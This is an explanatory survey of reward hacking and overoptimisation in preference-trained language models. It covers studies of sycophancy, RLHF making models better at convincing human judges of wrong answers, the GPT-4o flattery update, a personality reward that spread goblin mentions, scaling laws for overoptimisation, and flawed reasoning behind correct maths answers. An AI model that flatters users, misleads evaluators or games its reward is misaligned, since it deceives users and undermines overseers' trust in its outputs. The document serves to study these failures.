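Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Judges picked the best of four texts, so the researchers extended the Bradley–Terry formula to four options. Very little feedback was enough for a simple change of style. After 5,000 judgements, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerful text and 86% when it was vivid description. Models trained on 20,000 judgements did about equally well.

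Summarising was harder. After training on 60,000 judgements, the model became what Ziegler and colleagues called a "smart copier". It skipped introductory remarks and copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Judges still preferred its summaries to human-written ones, 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles.

The researchers had told judges to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. They found no unsupported statements in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries. But they suspected that some judges were checking mainly for copying, because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. The judges preferred the first three sentences of an article to its human-written summary. More judgements of this kind would have made the reward model match the judges' preference for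 copied text more precisely.

The researchers and the hired judges often disagreed, which was part of the difficulty. When choosing the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the judges only about 40% of the time. Random guessing would produce 25% agreement. The training system also needed judgements continuously, so by the time the researchers identified a poor judge, the reward model had sometimes already learned from that person's answers.

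In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues changed how they collected judgements. They gathered comparisons in large batches, gave judges detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement with the researchers. Judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). These figures are for choices between two summaries, where guessing would produce 50% agreement, so they exaggerate the improvement over the earlier study.

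The resulting models wrote much better summaries. People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to the human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. The new study also used larger models and changed the training algorithm, so better judgements were not the only possible reason for the improvement over 2019.

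Stiennon and colleagues then trained reward models of different sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy, the share of held-out human choices that the reward model predicted correctly, by about 1.1 percentage points. Collecting eight times as many comparisons, which is three doublings, therefore raised accuracy by only a little over 3 points. Doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8 points. Later work measured how the number of comparisons affects how much a policy can be trained before its intended reward starts to fall.

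Random disagreement between judges tends to average out over thousands of comparisons, but a preference that most judges share stays in the learned reward, and a policy can learn to exploit it.

### Length, flattery and persuasive mistakes

Length is easy for a policy to change. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether their larger reward model scored the edited versions higher. It did so for 82.8% of all edits, while a separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. When the edit also shortened the summary, the figures fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. The reward model had a stronger bias towards longer summaries than the people it was supposed to imitate.

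The trained policies wrote longer summaries. After controlling for length, people preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, about 5 percentage points less than without the control. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over a model of the same size trained by imitation, so most of the improvement was not due to length. The comparison doesn't show how long a good summary should be, because a longer summary can cover more of the original, and judges may reasonably value that.

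People also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants on four kinds of open-ended task and found that all five tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. They looked for a cause in existing human comparisons of responses, where people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored it higher. Selecting answers for high reward-model scores sometimes made them less truthful.

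In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could make mistakes harder to spot. They compared models before and after RLHF on questions about long passages and on programming problems. People had between three and ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct, and the researchers checked their verdicts against known solutions.

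Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems. The researchers had not asked the models to mislead anyone, but persuasive wrong answers received higher rewards than obviously wrong ones. The time limit probably made people easier to mislead, but judges who produce training data in bulk also work quickly.

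### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Flattery appeared on a much larger scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

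The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an invented example of how this can happen, the primary signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 1.0. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.88 to 0.68. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.70, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

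Before releasing the model, OpenAI tested it with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But this trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it could not easily reveal a fault in them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the favourable user data than to the testers' impressions.

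OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can enjoy a flattering answer now and regret following it a month later, but an immediate rating will capture only the enjoyment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed only the new reward, so the role of the ratings is plausible but unproven.

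### A reward for goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explained why ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins and gremlins more often. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI saw little reason for alarm until GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often.

Investigators found that mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as under other settings. Its instructions called for playful language but did not mention goblins.

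OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, answers containing either word tended to score higher under the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. The company did not explain how it built this reward, so it is unclear whether the preference came from human judges.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI's explanation was that a habit learned under one set of instructions can carry over to others, and that it had reused some of the model's answers as examples for later training. It found many examples that mentioned goblins in the training data for GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

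OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction twice barred the model from mentioning goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

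The mentions of goblins were mostly harmless, and they were easy to count because the words were unusual. A reward that slightly favoured overconfident answers could spread overconfidence in the same way, but searching for a single word would not find it.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which measures only whether it gives the better of two answers the higher score. But a policy also learns from how much higher that score is. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed that a policy can learn very slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model if that model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce.

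Suppose a policy produces four answers to a question, each with a probability of 25%, and two reward models score them on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Answer | True quality | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.9 |

Model A ranks all six pairs correctly. Model B reverses answers 2 and 3, so its accuracy is 83%. But the variance of Model B's scores (their average squared distance from the mean) is 0.0875, compared with 0.000125 for Model A. If the policy has one adjustable number per answer, and each update changes that number in proportion to the answer's probability times how far its score is above or below the average, a small first update using Model B improves the average true quality about 22 times as much as one using Model A.

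Multiplying Model A's scores by 30 would solve the problem here, but a reward model may already use its whole scale. Model A might give scores near 0 to gibberish and near 1 to brilliant answers, but the policy may rarely produce either. The same reward model might separate a stronger or weaker policy's answers well, so the best reward model depends on the policy it is training.

Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. With everything else fixed, this bound is proportional to the reward variance raised to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the bound ten times larger. Their proof that training can be faster with an inaccurate reward model than with a perfectly accurate one uses a simplified policy, with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. The proofs also assume exact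 updates, whereas real training estimates each update from a sample of answers.

They tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Since human judgements are expensive, they used a fixed "gold" reward model to represent the intended reward. They trained five ordinary reward models on its preferences, and made a sixth by compressing the gold model's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. The sixth model was perfectly accurate, while the other five correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. But training on the sixth model raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did.

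After one pass through the training questions, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the inclusion of the squeezed one is partly why accuracy looks unhelpful. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship varies with the choice of reward models.

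The training method matters too. The group-relative advantage divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would enlarge Model A's small gaps to a useful size, but also enlarge any noise in them. The main experiments used a method without this division, though Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also apply to the group-relative method. Instead of training, some developers generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Only the ranking of the answers matters then, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

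A reward model with varied scores still needs to be accurate. In a separate test of four publicly available reward models, the one with the most varied scores produced the largest increase in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise to match. Accuracy mattered more as training went on. For the first couple of passes through the questions, training on one of the ordinary reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the ordinary reward models, and in some cases it began to fall.

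## How far a flawed reward can be optimised

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before its answers start to get worse. They used a fixed gold reward model in place of human judges, as Razin and colleagues later did.

### Gold and proxy scores

Gao and colleagues used the gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

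They did this in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers without training the policy. Best-of-n still shifts the distribution of answers, with a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. This is 1.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence) for the best of 16 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

Gao and colleagues measured distance by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's average score to zero. Two formulas fitted the gold scores:

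Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's faults reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and its training data. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), but its formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where the slope is infinite.

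With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. The same β in the reinforcement learning formula would put the peak at about d = 8,100, so β values can't be compared between the two formulas. The table uses β = 0.4 for reinforcement learning, which gives a peak near d = 4.5.

| d | KL divergence | Best-of-n, β = 0.1 | Reinforcement learning, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
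| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 144 | −2.4 | 0.1 |

A score below zero means the answers are worse than they would have been without any optimisation. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that much of the theory measures losses against the best possible result, and that this comparison cannot distinguish a disappointing outcome from a harmful one.

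These numbers only illustrate the shape of the curves. Reaching d = 5 with best-of-n would mean choosing from about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fitted up to n = 60,000, a distance of about 3.2. This is stronger evidence than a fit to existing data, but it doesn't cover the whole range in the table.

### Larger reward models, more data, larger policies

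As the proxy reward model grew, β fell smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the model's parameter count. In the best-of-n formula, halving β doubles both the height of the peak and its distance from the start. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size of reward model, so a larger model helped only by lowering β.

More comparisons also raised the gold score, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one left it unchanged.

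Gao and colleagues found that the gold scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. They compared only these two sizes, and experiments in other environments have found sudden shifts as agents grow more capable.

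Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than against KL divergence.

Some training methods have no separate reward model to exploit. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the policy directly on the human comparisons. If training maximises a reward minus a KL penalty of weight β (a different β from the one in Gao's formulas), the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), up to a constant. An answer's reward can therefore be represented by β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a training loss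 that depends only on the policy and the comparisons.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) also found that quality rose and then fell as models moved further from their starting point. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, each with seven penalty weights, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. With weak penalties, the models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model declined almost at once, whereas the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods.

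Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact equation. The pattern remained after correcting for length, so the models were exploiting more than the judges' preference for long answers.

### Why the intended reward turns down

Random noise in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose each proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues show that when the proxy score rises, the expected gold score rises by a fixed share of the increase:

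variance of gold score ÷ (variance of gold score + variance of error)

If errors vary as much as quality does, only half of each extra proxy point is real improvement and the rest is error, so the proxy overstates progress but the gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline they saw in the gold score to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

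A theorem by Skalse and colleagues suggests that a designer cannot rule out such a fall in advance by choosing the proxy carefully. It shows that the only unhackable proxies are constant ones and ones that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. A simple version of their argument puts both rewards on a scale where the worst policy earns 0 and the best earns 1, and considers a policy that earns 0.7 by the proxy but only 0.3 by the true reward. A second policy, which flips a fair coin at the start and then follows either the best policy or the worst, earns 0.5 on average by both measures. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Whenever a policy's two scores differ, some weighted coin gives an average score between them, so a non-constant unhackable proxy must give every policy the same score as the true reward on this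 scale.

Allowing random choices can make an unhackable reward hackable, as the household robot example shows. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, but not the kitchen, was unhackable when the robot could only choose which rooms to clean. Suppose the robot can also randomise, cleaning all three rooms with probability 0.4 and otherwise none. On average, this plan earns 0.8 under the proxy reward and 1.2 under the owner's values. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both, so it scores higher on the proxy but is worse for the owner.

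If the set of possible policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or that act almost without randomness, does not solve the problem, because each of those sets still contains a continuous range of policies. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and it counts every possible switch between policies, however unlikely. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across a policy that solves climate change, but if such a policy existed and left the dishes dirty, the dishwashing reward would be hackable.

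*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examines how a policy changes during training. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later visits. In a small environment, all the possible descriptions form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction through it. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, the first stretch raises both, but movement along the face may raise only the proxy.

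In a simple example, an assistant can put up to 3 units of effort into an answer. Each unit of accuracy takes 2 units of effort, and each unit of polish takes 1. The user wants only accuracy, but the proxy reward is accuracy plus polish.

| Stage | Accuracy | Polish | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effort runs out | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| End of the slide | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

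At first, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to improve accuracy and polish equally. Once all the available effort is in use, the assistant can still raise the proxy by giving up accuracy for polish, gaining two units of polish for each unit of accuracy lost. The proxy itself hasn't changed, but it stops being a good guide once more polish means less accuracy.

Karwowski and colleagues paired true rewards with proxies at varying angles in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and did so less often when the two rewards were close together. That percentage depends on how they generated the environments and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models. The experiments do show that optimising a hackable proxy often causes no decline in the true reward.

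### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but a small movement can still do damage if the proxy's errors are occasionally enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

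Suppose the error in the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so that errors above 1,000 occur in one answer in a billion. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the original policy of about 0.15. If it instead produces answers with errors above a million, it needs them in only one answer in 100,000 for the same increase, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require a KL divergence of 50.

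Almost all the policy's answers are the same as before, so their average quality hardly changes even though the proxy reward has risen greatly. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist whenever the errors are heavy-tailed, however strict the limit on KL divergence, but not that ordinary training will find them. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, average quality keeps rising without limit as the designer relaxes the KL penalty, provided that quality has no upper limit.

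To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two openly available reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the results for random strings of text were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every possible string, so a more damaging one may exist.

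Kwa and colleagues' theorem implies that the gold score should have kept rising if the proxy's errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depended on quality. They give a small example in which the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers but makes large errors on middling ones. Although the errors average zero at every level of quality, selecting for the very highest scores yields mainly middling answers that happened to receive a large positive error.

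A bounded reward, such as one that runs only from 0 to 1, rules out the catastrophic case, but it can introduce a different fault. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose designer clips its rewards, which removes its incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues never found a clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, they find that the achievable improvement in the gold reward grows roughly as

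√min(log M, K)

Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit. Their model imagines a large collection of possible answers whose gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p, so p measures how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another. They prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain twice. For the KL part, they use a standard inequality: the average of any quantity f under a new policy is at most the KL divergence from the old policy plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Let f be t times an answer's reward above the mean, for some positive number t. The old policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so its answers follow the bell curve and the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

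gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the tightest bound comes from t = √(2K)/σ, which gives σ√(2K).

For the data part, M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. They give no information about any other answer, so its expected reward stays average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt, and no method can do better than picking the best of them. The expected maximum of m draws from a bell curve is roughly σ√(2 log m), which gives the other half of the bound.

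Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to this ceiling. Their method is to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which uses all M comparisons and reveals the answers' full ranking, and then pick the best suitable answer within the KL budget. Since the logarithm of a square root is half the original logarithm, this falls short of the ceiling by a factor of only about √2 when the budgets are large. The law has the same form when the labels are noisy.

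Square roots and logarithms both grow slowly, and the combination is slower still. The table assumes that K is too large to matter, and ignores p and the other constants:

| Comparisons | log M | √log M | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.63 | – |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 3.03 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 3.39 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 3.72 | 10% |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons multiplies the cost of labelling by ten and gives about 12% more improvement. If K were 6, the extra comparisons would give no improvement, because the KL budget would already be the limit in every row. The 12% is calculated from the simplified law and would be larger if each comparison helped with only a few prompts. With p = 0.005, the ceiling in the full formula would rise by about 22%.

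To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then found the highest gold reward each could reach with best-of-n, up to n = 8,192. A straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, while lines in √M or M fit far worse. When they randomly reversed about a third of the labels, the line in √log M still explained around 95% to 96%.

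The fit is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root. A straight line in log M fitted almost as well throughout, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues also added prompts to enlarge the dataset, with 300 comparisons for each prompt, so their results do not separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied ones. The search limit also makes the results harder to interpret, because the best of 8,192 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8, while the logarithm of 300,000 is 12.6. According to the law, data would have set the ceiling for the largest dataset only if p was below about 0.005.

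The theorem gives a ceiling but doesn't predict that the gold reward will fall once K exceeds it. Aouad and colleagues advise setting K near log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Developers would have to estimate p to follow this advice.

### Penalties, early stopping and pessimism

In Gao's experiments, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early. At any distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. Theory also gives little reason to expect a penalty to do better. It fails when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, and the guarantee for light-tailed errors no longer holds if those errors depend on quality.

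Early stopping has a firmer theoretical basis. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule that provably avoids the decline if the designer knows an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. For the assistant with limited effort, the angle is 45 degrees and the threshold is 1. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit on the first stretch and 0.45 on the slide, so the rule stops training at the corner, where accuracy is highest. If the designer had wrongly set the bound at 10 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.25, and training would have continued until accuracy reached zero.

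The rule can sacrifice reward because it guards against every true reward within the angle. If the user had valued polish as much as accuracy, stopping at the corner would have given up a third of the available reward. In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires an estimate of how often the policy takes each action in each state, which is hard to obtain for a language model.

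Developers can use an ensemble to try to find the untrustworthy scores and discount only those. They train several reward models and, when the models disagree about an answer, subtract a penalty from its average score. This gives a pessimistic estimate of the answer's quality. Suppose three models score one answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and another 1.0, 1.1 and 4.5. The second answer has the higher average, 2.2 against 2.0, but subtracting one standard deviation lowers it to about 0.2, while the first answer's score falls only to 1.9.

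The method works when the models make different mistakes, as they may on unfamiliar answers. But models trained on the same comparisons can share a mistake. If all three had learned that long answers are better, they would overrate a padded answer by similar amounts, leaving little disagreement to subtract. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which ensembles or pessimistic estimates reduced overoptimisation. In the title of one of these papers, Eisenstein and colleagues state that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

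Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, discounts rewards when models in an ensemble disagree and when annotators disagree, and reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents. The method assumes that the reward's error stays within a limit set by the amount of disagreement. This assumption fails when every model and annotator confidently makes the same error, which is also the kind of error a policy can exploit most reliably. The tests used grid worlds and simulated robots with artificial annotators, so they are weak evidence about language models.

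In Aouad's model, no remedy that uses only the original comparisons can raise the gain above the ceiling, because the proof covers every way of using them. Ensembles and penalties can bring a policy's gain closer to the ceiling or keep it from falling afterwards. The theorem assumes that the pairs were chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a developer who collects new comparisons of the policy's latest answers as the policy changes.

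Gao and colleagues estimated how much such updates might help. If a developer divides the same total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. In the earlier example, with β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, using two rounds would raise the gold score from 1.8 to about 3.0. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round can be added together, neither of which they tested. They also expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short.

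### What a gold reward model leaves untested

In these experiments, the gold model is right by definition, whereas people's choices can differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work and give the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. If the gold model had scored that trick highly, the gold score would have kept rising and the experiment would have counted as a success. The same applies to the persuasive wrong answers that human judges accepted after RLHF. A peak in the gold score therefore marks where the proxy and the gold model diverge, but the outputs may have started moving away from what people want before that point.

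The gold and proxy models may also resemble each other more than either resembles a person. Gao and colleagues built both from the same family of language models, and they warn that correlations between reward models could prevent the results from carrying over to human judgements. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as their judge, so the policy was not trained on the judge's own labels, but the judge was still a model rather than a person. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model that was much larger than their proxies and came from a different family. They tested selecting and reweighting answers from a fixed policy, and left human preferences and policy training to future work.

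Gao and colleagues thought none of the policies in their experiments was capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately. They expected that more capable systems might one day do so, and cautioned that their formulas might then no longer hold.

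## Rewarding steps instead of results

The reward models in Gao's experiments scored finished answers. Scoring each step instead can catch bad reasoning behind a correct answer. It also helps with the credit assignment problem, which is the difficulty of telling from one final score which steps contributed to it. But a person or a model then has to judge the steps, and a policy can learn to exploit those judgements too.

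### A right answer from two mistakes

Suppose a baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls, sells 50 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 2. A language model writes a five-step solution:

| Step | Is this step right? | Are all steps so far right? | Reward from the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 6 trays of 12 rolls. | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 2. 6 × 12 = 74 rolls. | No | No | 1 |
| 3. The baker sells 50 of them. | Yes | No | 1 |
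| 4. 74 − 50 = 22 rolls are left. | No | No | 1 |
| 5. 22 ÷ 2 = 11 bags. | Yes | No | 1 |

Step 2 adds two rolls too many and step 4 mistakenly drops two, so the model reaches the correct answer of 11. A checker that looks only at the final answer accepts the solution. If the checker rejects some of the model's other attempts, training makes both mistakes more likely.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a real example from a model trained only on final answers. The model was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly answered 12, but its reasoning included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

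Developers train a process reward model to predict whether each step is correct. To compare whole solutions, they combine its step scores into one number. If it gave the baker's five steps 0.98, 0.10, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.95, the product would be about 0.01, the lowest score 0.10 and the last score 0.95. Using the last score makes sense only if earlier mistakes lower the score the model gives the final step.

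### The first comparisons on mathematics

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which produced 9,856 step labels. In the comparison below, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model helped select one.

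| How the model trained | How a solution was selected | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
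| Imitation, then training on outcome-model scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then training on step scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows show that feedback on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as training on human-written solutions, but with more faulty reasoning behind them. The figures for faulty steps are rough. They come from 200 solutions per model, and the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, or 31.7% if one was enough.

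The outcome reward model did almost as well as the process reward model, even though it had learned only from final answers. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer itself. They warn that this finding may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting greater satisfaction.

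Step labels had a clearer advantage on harder problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, roughly 80 times as many labels as in the DeepMind study. A model based on GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, and a process reward model selected one solution per problem. The selected solution had the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process reward model was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

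These two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical sets, using the large process reward model instead of human annotators to label them. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Final-answer labels gave the worst, partly because they marked solutions as correct even when bad reasoning had led to the right answer. Labelling was about 2.6 times as data-efficient when most of the solutions chosen were wrong but convincing as when they were chosen at random.

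Lightman and colleagues think their results are consistent with the DeepMind study, because in their tests a small number of step labels worked about as well as a large number of final-answer labels. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the step labels in OpenAI's dataset are wrong.

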